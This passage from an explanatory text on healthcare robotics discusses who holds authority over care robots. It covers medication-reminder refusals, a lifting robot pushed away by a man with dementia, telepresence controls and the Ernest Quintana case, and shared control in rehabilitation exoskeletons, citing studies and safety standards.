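In the competence experiment, participants preferred that an error-prone human nurse obey the physician and force the medicine on the patient, but they made no such exception for an error-prone robot. They may have wanted an error-prone nurse to defer to someone who knows better, but that reasoning would seem to apply to the robot too. Laakasuo and colleagues could not explain the difference.

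The story makes it easy to approve of disobedience. The drug is not essential, the nurse knows this, and several of the ten statements are about the patient's rights and feelings, so force was likely to score badly. Nobody in the story asks the patient why they refused. The results support a robot that stops when a patient says no, but they are much weaker support for one that decides by itself that a doctor's prescription is unnecessary.

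A later experiment with 524 people in Portugal and Brazil used a version of the story without force. A human or robot carer told a patient either what he would gain by taking a medicine or what he would lose by refusing it, and then either accepted his refusal or did not. Participants found it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal. They saw a carer who did so as warmer but less competent and less trustworthy. Patients might like a robot that accepts a refusal but rely on it less, which is one more reason for it to fetch a nurse who can explain what the medicine is for.

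The patient's wishes also affected judgments about the end of life. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. Participants approved less of a decision to withdraw life support when an AI doctor made it than when a human doctor did. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support on, and in cases of active euthanasia, such as removing a respirator because the patient demanded it.

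### Two designs for a refused tablet

If a patient refuses a tablet, a reminder robot can remind her again, accept the refusal or tell somebody.

The Andersons, who discussed the patient asking for a fourth glass of wine, had a computer program learn when a robot should accept a patient's refusal and when it should challenge it. They gave the program cases in which ethicists agreed on the right answer, and scored each possible action for how well it prevented harm, did good and respected the patient's autonomy. The general principle it derived is that the robot should challenge a refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously violate the duty to do good, and otherwise accept it.

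To apply the principle, a doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit the patient would lose, and how soon each would happen. The robot starts with reminders. If the patient keeps refusing and serious harm gets close, the robot notifies an overseer, such as the doctor. It would probably notify someone about a refused heart drug but might never do so for a refused painkiller.

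The robot doesn't have to judge her capacity, which is an advantage. But she may have capacity and still refuse the heart drug, so the call should start a conversation rather than override her decision. In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons themselves recommend keeping people involved where there is no agreement about the ethics.

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) starts from the same dilemma but lets a care home adjust the robot's "character". In the paper's simulation, a resident snoozes a reminder, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. One rule forbids the robot to disobey the resident, and another requires it to report to a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. The robot may break a rule only if the stored opinions of an experienced care practitioner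 support doing so and the result fits its settings for autonomy, wellbeing and risk.

The software gives each action a score for autonomy:

| Robot's action | Autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Obeys the resident's instruction | 1 |
| Only records the missed dose | 0.5 |
| Reminds her again, for the nth time | −0.1 × n |
| Disobeys her, or reports to a care worker at once | −0.7 |
| Physically restrains her | −1 |

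By the seventh extra reminder, nagging scores as badly as reporting the resident to the care worker, which itself scores surprisingly close to physical restraint. A resident may resent a phone call about her tablets, but most people would surely think it far worse for a machine to hold them down. A home that used such scores should put a much larger gap between reporting and restraint.

Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters on six cases, covering three levels of medical importance, each with either no earlier missed doses or two. When a missed dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker. They differed over less important medicines such as a painkiller. With no earlier missed doses, two robots reminded the resident again and eventually just recorded the missed dose, while the one that put wellbeing first alerted the care worker. The fourth, which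 put autonomy first but avoided risk, kept reminding the resident indefinitely.

Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for a robot that kept asking a patient about a painkiller, which is a poor way to respect her autonomy.

The simulated resident never says no. She only snoozes and acknowledges reminders, which could mean that she forgot. If a real resident says, "I've decided not to take these, they make me dizzy", the robot should pass her words on to the nurse, who would learn much more from them than from a missed dose.

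### A man with dementia pushes the lifting robot away

Suppose a care worker sends a lifting robot to move a man with dementia from his bed to his wheelchair for breakfast. When the robot slides an arm behind his back, he groans and pushes it away.

If a patient pushes the robot's arm away as it is about to lift him out of bed, the robot stops before it takes his weight. If it already had him in the air, it would first lower him back onto the bed. It does not have to work out whether he meant to refuse, because pain or fright would also be a good reason to stop. It then calls the care worker and reports that he pushed the arm away at 7:32 and is still in bed. It should not record him as "aggressive", because the next shift may believe it.

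The care worker comes and tries to find out why he seems unwilling. He may be in pain, need the toilet or not know what the machine is. She sits where he can see her, shows him the wheelchair and explains in a few words. If he then seems willing, the robot can try again with her beside him.

If the patient still pushes the robot's arm away and the staff member has reason to doubt his capacity, she assesses it for this decision only. She checks whether he understands that the robot would take him to breakfast, whether he can remember that for long enough to choose, and whether he can weigh it against staying in bed. Pushing the arm away may be how he communicates his choice. If he has capacity, he stays in bed and somebody brings him breakfast.

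If he lacks capacity, his objection still matters in deciding what is best for him. The care worker could wait 20 minutes, ask a colleague he likes better or use a sliding board. Getting him up for breakfast would not justify lifting him by force, because eating in bed would do him little harm. A brief lift against his resistance might be justified if he were lying in a wet bed with a pressure sore and gentler attempts had failed, and it certainly would be in a fire. During a forced lift, she should stay beside him and control the movement, because how much force is proportionate can change within seconds.

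If a resident is frightened of being lifted by a robot, his daughter may agree to the lift as his surrogate, but her agreement will not make him less frightened. American state laws have typically not covered what happens when a patient objects to a surrogate deciding for him. The Uniform Law Commission set out to fill that gap in its 2023 act. If the resident pushes the robot away most mornings, the home should review his care plan instead of repeating the struggle every day.

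### Does stopping abandon people who need care?

A simple rule would have the robot stop, report the refusal and let a person assess the patient's capacity, but this could lead to neglect. People with dementia may resist washing, lifting and medicine for weeks, and someone delirious from an infection may refuse the antibiotic that would clear the delirium. At night, when one care worker covers two floors, a resident could lie in a wet bed for an hour waiting for someone to come. A short-staffed home might even welcome refusals, because each one saves work and would look in the robot's log like respect for the resident's wishes.

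This objection is serious, but it mostly concerns what happens after the robot stops. If the robot carried on, the man would get to breakfast, but staff might not discover that he groaned because he had a broken rib. The robot therefore has to report that it has stopped by calling someone who must answer within a time limit, and call the next person if they don't, as in a dispute between staff. A missed walk can wait an hour or two, but a man in a wet bed needs someone within minutes. A home without enough staff to answer these calls can't safely use the robot on people who may resist it.

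The last part of the rule needs changing. If staff assess capacity whenever somebody refuses, and never when somebody agrees, they are treating refusal as a sign of incapacity. English law presumes that an adult has capacity, and the Utah Code has a similar presumption in *75A-9-103. Presumption of capacity* (2025). The woman who sent the walking robot away has given nobody a reason to doubt her capacity. Her nurse should ask why she refused, explain the risks of staying in bed and accept her answer. A resident who lets the robot do anything to him may need an assessment that nobody thinks to make, because he may not understand what he is agreeing to.

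So a better rule is for the robot to stop and call someone, who can find out why the patient refused. An assessment should follow only if there is a reason for one. As with overrides, a count of refusals would not reveal neglect, so a home would also need to record how long each person waited and whether they eventually got the care they needed.

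## Who is in charge when a physician controls the robot from elsewhere?

The physician decides on the medical advice and usually drives the robot, the nurse at the bedside should be able to stop it, and the patient decides whether the visit goes ahead. Real telepresence robots only partly match this division, because the physician has most of the controls and a patient in bed may not be able to reach any.

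### Who has which control

The VITA is a hospital telepresence robot about 1.7 metres tall. The FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, cleared it in November 2012 as the RP-VITA. Teladoc Health's *VITA User Guide* (2021) describes a screen on the robot's head that shows the physician's face and a touchscreen on its chest for people in the room. The robot automatically accepts calls from authorised physicians, so nobody at the bedside has to answer.

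The table combines that guide with Teladoc Health's *Provider Access Software for Windows User Guide*, updated in January 2023, which covers the physician's side.

| Control | Remote physician | Person beside the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Steers, or picks a destination | Picks a destination |
| Stopping the wheels | Stops steering, or cancels the trip | Taps the chest screen during an automatic trip, or presses the red emergency button |
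| Camera | Aims and zooms | Can pause the video |
| Sound | Mutes her own microphone, sets the robot's volume | Mutes the robot's microphone, sets its volume |
| Recording | Starts and stops it | No control listed |
| Other viewers | Admits, hides or removes them | No control listed |
| Ending the call | Yes | Yes |

The red button disables only the wheels. If a nurse presses it because the patient wants privacy, the camera and microphone stay on, and the nurse still has to pause the video and mute the sound or end the call. Visitors can also use the chest screen unless the hospital has set a passcode. The patient may have to ask someone else to press the button.

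In an ordinary video call, the person in the room chooses where to point the camera. A robot that the caller can drive takes that choice away, as *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems* (2015) points out. Simpler equipment leaves bedside staff with more of that choice. Under Mount Sinai's *ICU Tele-Intensivist Supervision Tip Sheet* (2020), they wheel a cart to the foot of the bed and lock its wheels, and the remote physician moves only the cart's head.

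### Permissions during a remote visit

Suppose the woman with the new hip becomes short of breath at nine in the evening, and the nearest lung specialist is at home 60 miles away. The nurse asks the specialist for a video visit.

Although the specialist's account lets her connect to the robot, the nurse should go in first and ask the patient whether the specialist may come in, just as a doctor in the corridor would knock. Teladoc Health's software can hold back the picture until people in the room say they are ready, although the sound is already on. This feature is off unless a hospital asks for it. The software also lets a driver override the collision sensors and push a door open with the robot's bumper. Drivers should not do this to a patient's door unless the nurse agrees.

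Other people may be watching, because up to three colleagues can join through the same software and the physician can invite others by phone or email. The patient normally sees and hears colleagues who join, but the physician can hide them, and a hospital can make hiding them the default. The physician should therefore name everyone on the call. The patient can send away anyone her care does not require, such as a student.

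The patient can also refuse the examination, as she could with a doctor at the bedside. But the camera has the equivalent of a 120-fold zoom, and the patient cannot tell how closely the specialist is looking. The specialist should say what she wants to look at before zooming in. Either the specialist or the nurse can turn on a small picture on the robot's screen that shows the patient what the specialist sees. If the examination requires pressing on the patient's calf, the nurse does it, and the patient can tell him to stop.

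Recording needs separate permission. The robot's screen shows the word "Recording" while the physician records, but she can turn this notice off with a right-click. Hospitals should forbid turning it off, because patients cannot object to a recording they don't know about. Staff may also object to being recorded. In interviews for *Clinicians' Perceptions and Potential Applications of Robotics for Task Automation*, a 2025 study in critical care, one participant worried about recordings "being used against staff", while three others thought staff who followed protocol had nothing to fear.

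Before the call ends, the nurse reads back any new orders. If the patient wants the specialist to leave sooner, the nurse ends the call. The robot should then go back to its dock, since the specialist's permission to look around the room ends with the call.

If the patient is asleep, the nurse should wake her before the robot comes in, or postpone a visit that can wait. In an emergency, staff can start without her agreement if they cannot wake her. If she is confused, a surrogate may be able to agree to the visit, but a face on a moving machine could still frighten her. If it does, the nurse can send the robot out and describe her condition to the specialist by phone.

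In a shared room, the patient cannot give permission on behalf of the person in the next bed. The nurse should ask that neighbour, draw the curtain and keep the camera pointed away from them. Teladoc Health's installation notes suggest a similar precaution, stopping the robot with its back to the door. The VITA also has a telephone handset that keeps the physician's voice private, though the neighbour will still hear the patient's answers. A separate room is much better for giving bad news.

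### Ernest Quintana and the doctor on the screen

On Sunday, 3 March 2019, an ambulance took Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, to the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. It was his third hospital visit in 15 days, according to Advisory Board (2019), and his family knew he was dying. CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die* dates the video call to Monday, just after his daughter left his bedside.

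His granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, was alone with him when a nurse said a doctor would be making his rounds. A machine showing live video of a doctor then came into the room. According to Wilharm, the doctor said the results showed "there's no lung left" (CBS News, *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit*, 2019). When she mentioned hospice care at home, he said he did not know whether her grandfather would get home.

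Quintana was hard of hearing in one ear, and the machine could not reach the side of his better ear, so Wilharm had to repeat the news to him. A nurse had come in with the machine but stayed silent. Quintana died on the Tuesday. His daughter Catherine said that news like this "should be done by a human being and not a machine".

Kaiser apologised for falling short of the family's expectations but disputed much of the coverage. It objected to the word "robot" because a live physician was speaking. It said the call followed earlier in-person visits and did not deliver the initial diagnosis. Video also allowed a small hospital to offer a critical care specialist at any hour. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a family can know the diagnosis and still be shocked by a scan result showing that the patient has only days to live.

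The family wanted patients to be able to choose between seeing a doctor in person and on video, ABC7 News reported. Kaiser promised to review how it used video but announced no specific change in its statements. Its standard practice was already to have a nurse or another physician in the room.

The family objected mainly to the use of a screen, but a doctor at the bedside could also have given Quintana the result while his wife and daughter were out, without asking whether he wanted to wait for them. The physician had the authority to tell Quintana his prognosis, but Quintana should have had the authority to decide when to hear it, who would be there and whether a screen was acceptable. The nurse could have asked the doctor to pause while somebody phoned the daughter, and repeated the doctor's words so that Wilharm did not have to.

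### Who chooses how a patient hears bad news?

*The Problem With Doctors Communicating via Robot is Attitudes About Technology* (Selinger and Caplan, 2019) argues that only the patient should decide whether video is acceptable for a conversation about dying. It responds to Joel Zivot, an intensive care physician who defended video after using it to talk to a dying man's family 200 miles away. Zivot thought the real problem was that doctors communicate badly. Selinger and Caplan reply that some people would feel disrespected by even the kindest doctor on a screen, and that Zivot never mentions asking the family for consent.

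One proposal is for hospitals to ask patients at admission whether they would accept bad news by video, using a form that says video calls might include a grim prognosis. A patient who cannot breathe is unlikely to read a form carefully. But asking early helps, because a nurse who asks just before the call more or less reveals the news. Hospitals would probably do best to ask every patient aloud on arrival and let them change their answer later.

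Clinicians mostly share the family's preference. In *Virtual consultations*, a 2024 survey of cancer and palliative care staff, all 79 respondents to one question nearly always preferred to break bad news face to face. But one of the cancer doctors warned against "a blanket rule". In *First the relationship, then the technology*, a 2025 study, a clinician who had seen a patient travel a long way to receive bad news suggested letting patients choose. On a ward at night, a patient who refuses video may have to wait until morning for the result, which some would prefer but which would keep others awake wondering.

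### What studies of remote care have found

Remote physicians reach patients faster. In one comparison in *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a 2022 systematic review, physicians took an average of 9 minutes to respond to pages with a telepresence robot, against 218 minutes with conventional care. The evidence on survival is much weaker. The review lists a 25% fall in mortality from remote rounding, but this comes from 5 deaths among 42 patients against 6 among 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75). Remote physicians also ordered more treatment through a robot than by telephone, but this does not show that patients did better.

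Recent research mostly covers virtual nursing, where a remote nurse takes over tasks such as admissions. Baptist Memorial Health Care uses robots for this, but other hospitals use fixed screens. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review from October 2026, reports generally positive experiences among patients and nurses. It also describes a retrospective evaluation that found no significant difference from usual care in deaths, transfers to intensive care or length of stay. The estimate for deaths ranged from 0.33 percentage points fewer to 1.18 more, so a modest increase in deaths cannot be ruled out. Another retrospective study, in emergency departments, linked virtual admission assessments to a median wait of about 430 minutes instead of 526.

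Many bedside nurses see limited benefit from virtual nursing. Muir, Maye and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients*, surveyed 880 nurses at hospitals with virtual nursing, and 57% said it had not reduced their workload. Just over half said it improved the quality of care, but only 11% said it did so "by a lot". The survey collected opinions at one time and had no measurements from before virtual nursing began.

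Communication between virtual and bedside nurses seems to matter a good deal. *Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting*, a 2026 study, drew on interviews with 16 people involved in a pilot on a 35-bed unit at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Staff moved from resistance to acceptance, and direct channels between the virtual and bedside nurses were a main theme. Seven of the 16 were executives or managers, who may have had more reason to like the project.

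None of this measures what it is like for a nurse to do hands-on work for a remote physician. A virtual nurse often does paperwork for the bedside nurse, whereas a remote physician may ask the bedside nurse to move the patient, hold a stethoscope and explain what the patient did not hear. Hospitals should count these tasks when deciding how many nurses a night shift needs.

### Licences, privileges and consent

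In the United States, a remote physician generally needs a licence valid in the state where the patient is. The patient's hospital must also grant her privileges, or permission to do particular kinds of work there. Since 2011, Medicare's rules have let a hospital rely on checks by the remote physician's own hospital, under a written agreement, so a small hospital doesn't have to vet dozens of specialists it may rarely call. In return, the patient's hospital must report complaints and adverse events to the physician's hospital.

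Separately, Teladoc Health and the facility where the clinician works both approve each new account for the robot's software. That facility may not be the patient's hospital, so the patient's hospital should make sure that access to its robots ends when a physician's privileges end.

Consent rules vary by state. California's Business and Professions Code requires the provider who starts a telehealth visit to tell the patient about it and get spoken or written consent. But a patient can agree to a video visit without knowing that the doctor will use it to tell her she is dying.

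### When the link fails or the nurse disagrees

If the link fails, the nurse and any physician in the building take over. Teladoc Health tells users to have a tested backup, which could be a phone number agreed before the call. Sound can fail in only one direction, so the specialist might hear the ward while nobody there hears her. The nurse should act on an order only after reading it back and hearing her confirm it.

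The robot may also move with nobody driving it. According to Teladoc Health, a VITA that loses its Wi-Fi signal can return to its dock by itself. That is sensible in an empty corridor but dangerous if a cable still connects the robot to other equipment. Staff are supposed to press the red button before plugging in video equipment, and they should also press it if the robot moves off at a bad moment.

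A nurse's duty to question an unsafe order applies to remote orders too, and the nurse often has better evidence than the physician. Teladoc Health warns that the colours on screen may not be exact, so if the nurse says the patient looks pale and the remote specialist disagrees, the specialist should believe the nurse, though the specialist may still be right about the treatment. If they cannot agree, the nurse needs to call a physician who can examine the patient in person. The specialist may work for another organisation, so the ward's list of people to call should include someone in the patient's own hospital.

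A VITA has no arms, so the nurse can refuse a remote physician's order by not carrying it out. A physician driving a robot with arms, such as Alter-Ego, might be able to hand the patient something herself. The nurse would then need a control that blocks the robot's arms as well as its wheels.

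## Who controls a rehabilitation robot worn by the patient?

The therapist, the patient and the robot's software jointly determine how a worn robot moves, an arrangement called shared control. The therapist chooses the exercise and its limits, the patient tries to move, and the software, called the controller, calculates how much the motors should help. The controller recalculates these forces many times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one, whereas staff can check instructions to a delivery robot one at a time.

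Suppose a man is relearning to walk on a treadmill after a stroke. He wears an exoskeleton, a powered frame with motors at the hips and knees, and a harness carries part of his weight. If his right foot swings too low, the controller has to correct it within a fraction of a second. The foot would land before the therapist could give an instruction, so she has to make most of her decisions in advance, by choosing settings.

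### How the controller divides up a movement

The simplest method blends two commands:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_robot

Here u_human is the movement the patient is trying to make, u_robot is the planned movement, and a is the patient's share, from 0 to 1. Suppose the man's own effort would bend his knee at 10 degrees a second and the planned speed is 30. If a is 0.25, the knee bends at 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30 = 25 degrees a second. If he stops trying, it still bends at 22.5. If he tries to straighten it at 10 degrees a second, it bends at 20. If a were 0.75, the same effort would hold the knee still. So whoever sets the patient's share decides whether he can stop his own leg by resisting. The formula is a simplification, because his muscles also act on the joint directly.

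Many robots help more like a spring, as Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, explain. The motors do nothing while the limb is near a planned path, and push harder the further it strays:

F = K × (d − d₀) if d is greater than d₀, otherwise F = 0

F is the force, d is the distance from the path, d₀ is the deviation the controller tolerates, and K is the stiffness. With K at 4 newtons per centimetre and d₀ at 1 centimetre, a foot 3 centimetres off the path gets a push of 8 newtons. Controllers often add damping to keep the limb from bouncing.

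Engineers who set the planned path also have some authority, even though they are not in the room. They commonly base the path on a mathematical model or on recordings of healthy people moving. Others copy the movement of the patient's good limb, or record the path while a therapist guides the patient. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer found no rigorous evidence that a normal path is the best one for recovery.

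Assist-as-needed control adjusts the help from one attempt to the next. A common rule is:

P_next = f × P + g × e

P is the current level of help, e is the patient's error, g sets how strongly the controller reacts to errors, and f is a "forgetting factor". If f is below 1, the help shrinks whenever errors are small. In the invented example below, an arm robot starts by giving 10 newtons of help, g is 2 newtons per centimetre, and f is either 0.8 or 1.

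| Attempt | Error (cm) | Help if f = 0.8 (newtons) | Help if f = 1 (newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 14.0 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 13.2 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 11.6 | 19 |
| 5 | – | 9.2 | 19 |

With f at 0.8, the help after the first attempt becomes 0.8 × 10 + 2 × 3 = 14 newtons, then falls as the patient improves. With f at 1, the help never falls, even after a perfect attempt. In practice the errors would differ between the two columns, because the amount of help affects them.

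### Why too much help is a problem

Patients tend to put in less effort when a robot gives them more help. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe a study in which people with incomplete spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy walking in a stiffly controlled robot than when therapists helped them manually. In another study, stroke patients let an adaptive robot do much of the work of lifting their arms. When the researchers added a forgetting factor, the patients worked harder and their errors rose only slightly.

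*Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) calls this "slacking" and defines it as a slow, automatic fall in effort when errors are small. A patient who slacks is not necessarily lazy. Like the controller, the nervous system seems to have a forgetting factor, so the patient and the controller may be reducing their effort at the same time. If the controller reduces its help too slowly, the motors end up doing most of the work.

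This matters because researchers think effort drives recovery. Guidance can also change the task, since walking with a machine that corrects every step requires less balance and planning than walking without one.

With too little help, a patient who cannot lift his foot may trip, and repeated failure is discouraging. One stroke survivor told Reinkensmeyer's group, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?"

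### What trials of control strategies have found

Most trials compare a robot with ordinary therapy, so they cannot isolate the effect of the robot's help. In *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026) looked for randomised trials in which both groups trained in similar ways and differed mainly in the help they received. They found 13 and pooled nine of them, with 272 stroke survivors. The table gives results from five of the nine on the 66-point Fugl-Meyer arm scale.

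| Comparison | People | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Assist-as-needed or constant guidance | 19 and 19 | 4.0 and 2.0 |
| High or low help with finger movements | 15 and 15 | 2.7 and 2.2 |
| Help throughout the training or for half of it | 7 and 6 | 9.1 and 5.8 |
| Help or no help with hand exercises | 9 and 10 | 5.1 and 5.7 |
| Motorised or unpowered arm support | 10 and 9 | 2.6 and 5.4 |

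Across the nine trials, the groups given more help, or the newer kind of help, did better by 0.43 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.86, so there may be no benefit. Choudhuri and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

The first row is the best support for assist-as-needed control, but the difference was only two points and the participants had mild impairments. A spinal cord injury trial with seven people in each group found no significant difference between assist-as-needed control and fixed assistance.

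In the finger trial, people succeeded on 82% of attempts with high help and 55% with low help. Recovery was similar, but people with high help tended to be more motivated, especially those with severe impairments. *Impact of the robotic-assistance level on upper extremity function in stroke patients*, an analysis of an earlier trial, similarly recommends more help for severely impaired arms and less for mildly impaired ones. One setting will not suit everyone, so a therapist should be able to change the range within which the controller adapts.

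We can learn little about slacking from the pooled result, because Choudhuri and colleagues excluded trials in which one group had to try harder than the other, such as comparisons of active with passive movement. The exclusion makes sense for isolating the robot's help, but it removes the trials in which a difference in effort would show. Other evidence suggests that passive movement works poorly. *Robot-Assisted Therapy in Upper Extremity Hemiparesis* reports a trial in which intensive passive motion by a machine had no advantage over low-intensity usual care. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a walking robot, with no measures against slacking, and the other involved passive wrist movements.

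### Who can change what on a real device

The therapist usually controls the most settings. In *Intra- and inter-day effects of novel robot-assisted hand movement training*, the operator of a hand robot uses a tablet to set the motor speed, the target angle and the number of repetitions. The motors help only if the patient's fingers don't reach the target in time. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe an arm support that a clinician adjusts by adding or removing elastic bands, which have the advantage over software that anyone can see how many there are.

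Patients can control some robots through their muscles. Electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical activity of a contracting muscle. The controller either starts to help once this signal is strong enough or helps in proportion to it. Proportional help gives the patient more control, because he chooses the movement and the motors add strength. But sweat, electrode placement and neighbouring muscles all affect the signal, so staff have to recalibrate the system for every session. If a stroke has disrupted the patient's coordination, the robot may also move in a way he did not intend. When the signal only has to be strong enough to start the help, the patient can trigger it and then stop making an effort. Arantes, Bressan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of a novel real-time adaptive assist-as-needed controller*, piloted a controller that uses muscle signals to prevent this.

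Some robots use brain signals instead. In one trial that Choudhuri and colleagues reviewed, 16 people whose robot helped when they intended to move gained 3.4 points on a 54-point version of the arm scale, while 14 people whose robot helped regardless of their intentions gained 0.35. A similar trial with 74 people found no significant difference between groups.

Hard limits on the robot's movement should apply whatever the therapist, the patient or the controller does. In one study in the review *Effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy on ankle rehabilitation*, researchers set the robot's range of motion below what the patient's ankle could manage and its speed low enough not to trigger spasticity, an involuntary tightening of the muscles. COVR's *Test prevention of spatial overreaching for the subject* (2021) gives a protocol for checking a range limit with an artificial limb fitted with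 sensors.

Force limits are harder to set. Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, identified excessive force on soft tissue, muscles and joints as the most relevant hazard, but found a lack of acceptable limit values for skin and joints. An illness can change how a patient feels pain, so he may not complain when a strap is injuring him. The maximum force on the therapist's screen is therefore partly the manufacturer's judgment, and staff still need to check the patient's skin.

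### The safety standard

The international safety standard for these robots, IEC 80601-2-78, distinguishes two kinds of stop (IEC, 2019). A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, as a last resort, and the robot must not restart automatically. The robot triggers a protective stop itself when it detects a possible danger, and its software may then help it restart. Neither kind has to cut all the power. During a protective stop, the motors may keep holding the patient or a limb steady, which could prevent a fall mid-step.

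An emergency stop is useful only if the patient can reach it. A stroke often weakens one hand and can take away speech, so a patient on a treadmill needs a button on their stronger side. The ankle review warns that a sudden stop may itself injure the foot.

The standard requires manufacturers to consider what could go wrong if the operator loses track of what the robot is doing. This could easily happen with assist-as-needed control. The therapist might choose a medium level of help and not notice that the controller has since halved it. If she then sees the man's foot drag and raises the setting, the help may jump by more than she expects. Her screen should show the current level of help next to the level she chose.

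The amended version, IEC (2024), includes diagrams of three forms of shared control. The patient and the robot share control by themselves, the operator shares it with them, or the operator only adjusts how the two share it. The man's session is the last kind because the therapist changes settings but does not move his legs.

DIN's *IEC/DIS 80601-2-78* (2026) lists 28 August 2026 as the end of the public enquiry on the draft second edition. According to EVS's *prEN IEC 80601-2-78* (2026), the draft covers exoskeletons and robotic walkers but not robotic hoists, for which it cites a standard on personal care robots. A ward's walking and lifting robots could therefore be designed to different standards, and staff should not assume that the robots' stop buttons work the same way.

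### When the therapist wears an exoskeleton too

Some researchers have tried to give the therapist more direct control. In *Therapist-Exoskeleton-Patient Interaction for Gait Therapy*, Küçüktabak, Short and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary exoskeletons underuse therapists' skills, partly because the machines often follow paths computed in advance. They put a therapist and a patient in separate exoskeletons, facing each other on treadmills, and linked the two at the hips and knees through software that imitates springs. When the therapist bends her knee further than the patient bends his, the motors pull his knee towards her angle and her knee towards his.

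At a stiffness of 60 newton-metres per radian, a 10-degree difference produces a turning force of about 10 newton-metres on the patient. The therapist's side has its own stiffness setting, which went as low as 25 in the study, while the patients' settings ranged from 49 to 64. At the lowest setting, the therapist would feel roughly half the force a patient felt, or less, and might underestimate how hard he was resisting.

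Eight people with long-standing strokes tried the coupled exoskeletons on one day and ordinary manual help on another, for 30 minutes each. The average step of the weaker leg was 31.7 centimetres with the exoskeletons and 23.0 centimetres with manual help. The patients' own muscles still supplied about 58% of the turning force at the weaker knee as the leg swung forward in the exoskeleton.

These results are promising but do not show better recovery, because the researchers did not test how people walked afterwards. The comparison may also overstate the exoskeletons' advantage. These patients already walked fairly well, and therapists would normally make walking harder for such patients instead of moving their legs for them.

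The study gives some idea of what therapists need to control. Küçüktabak and colleagues call for simpler treadmill speed controls, a way to change the stiffness while the patient is walking, and software that learns the preferences of both therapist and patient. Patients rated the two kinds of session about equally for fun and value. The questions were about motivation, enjoyment and difficulty, so the answers are little evidence of which settings patients would like to control themselves.

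A cheaper design uses only one exoskeleton, worn by the patient. In *Unidirectional Human-Robot-Human Physical Interaction for Gait Training* (2024), the therapist wears a suit of motion sensors, and the exoskeleton follows the therapist's movements. This also saves the time it takes to put on a second exoskeleton, but the therapist cannot feel the patient push back.

*Learning Therapist Policy from Therapist-Exoskeleton-Patient Interaction* (2026) explores teaching a controller to guide patients as a therapist does. Such a controller could also learn techniques that suit only some patients. The therapist in the 2025 study seems to have deliberately exaggerated the movement of the weaker leg, which might suit those eight people but not someone with a painful hip.

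### The therapist raises the help and the patient resists

Suppose the therapist increases the robot's assistance because the man's right foot keeps dragging. A few steps later, his leg starts pushing against the motors. He may be having a spasm, the frame may be hurting him, or he may want the machine to stop. He may also be trying hard to walk, but at his own pace or along his own path.

The controller cannot reliably tell a deliberate push from a spasm or the pull of a limp limb, because the force can look the same in each case. *Evaluation of upper extremity robot-assistances in subacute and chronic stroke subjects* found that the average force opposed the robot's guidance, and concluded that most patients were letting the robot do the work. Muscle signals might show whether a limb is limp, but muscles are active in both a spasm and a deliberate push.

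Assist-as-needed control can make the conflict worse by treating resistance as error. In the earlier example, with f at 0.8, the help had fallen to 9.2 newtons by the fifth attempt. If the patient now resists and misses the target by 6 centimetres, the help rises to 19.4 newtons. If he then resists harder and misses by 8, it rises to 31.5, more than three times the force at the fifth attempt. He may be unable to overpower the robot, because most rehabilitation robots are strong enough to complete a movement even when the patient's muscles are tight, according to *Design and preliminary evaluation of the FINGER rehabilitation robot*.

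The controller should therefore stop increasing the help when the opposing force passes a limit, whatever the therapist has selected. It should then slow the treadmill to a stop and reduce the force guiding the patient's legs, while the harness keeps carrying his weight. The therapist then asks what is wrong, using questions the patient can answer by nodding or pointing if he cannot speak.

What she does next depends on the cause. For a spasm, she can wait for the muscle to relax and restart more slowly. For pain, she should check the straps and whether the robot's joints line up with his. If he was trying to walk in his own way, she should probably have the robot help less and let him make some mistakes. If he wants to stop, the session ends, since he can refuse treatment even when it would help him.

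The main drawback of the limit is that a patient with severe spasticity might trigger it every few steps and get hardly any practice. The therapist should be able to adjust the limit for each patient, up to a fixed maximum, but not switch it off. After a brief spasm, the robot could ease off and continue by itself once the force disappears. If the resistance lasts or soon comes back, or if the patient says "stop" or presses the button, only the therapist should be able to restart the robot, and only after the patient agrees.

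The patient should also be able to lower the guiding force without asking, within a range the therapist has checked is safe. Low guidance often makes the patient work harder, and if he does use it to avoid hard work, the therapist can see the setting and talk to him about it. Raising the force again should require both of them to agree, because the therapist can judge what might help his walking and the patient can feel what the force is doing to his leg.

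## Who decides whether a care home resident may use a social robot?

Staff usually decide whether a resident may use a social robot, and they can do so without giving the robot any commands. The best-studied social robot in care homes is PARO, a robotic baby seal from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. It is 57 centimetres long, weighs 2.55 kilograms, and responds to voices and stroking by moving its flippers, blinking and crying like a seal pup. It cannot crawl, so somebody has to carry it from place to place.

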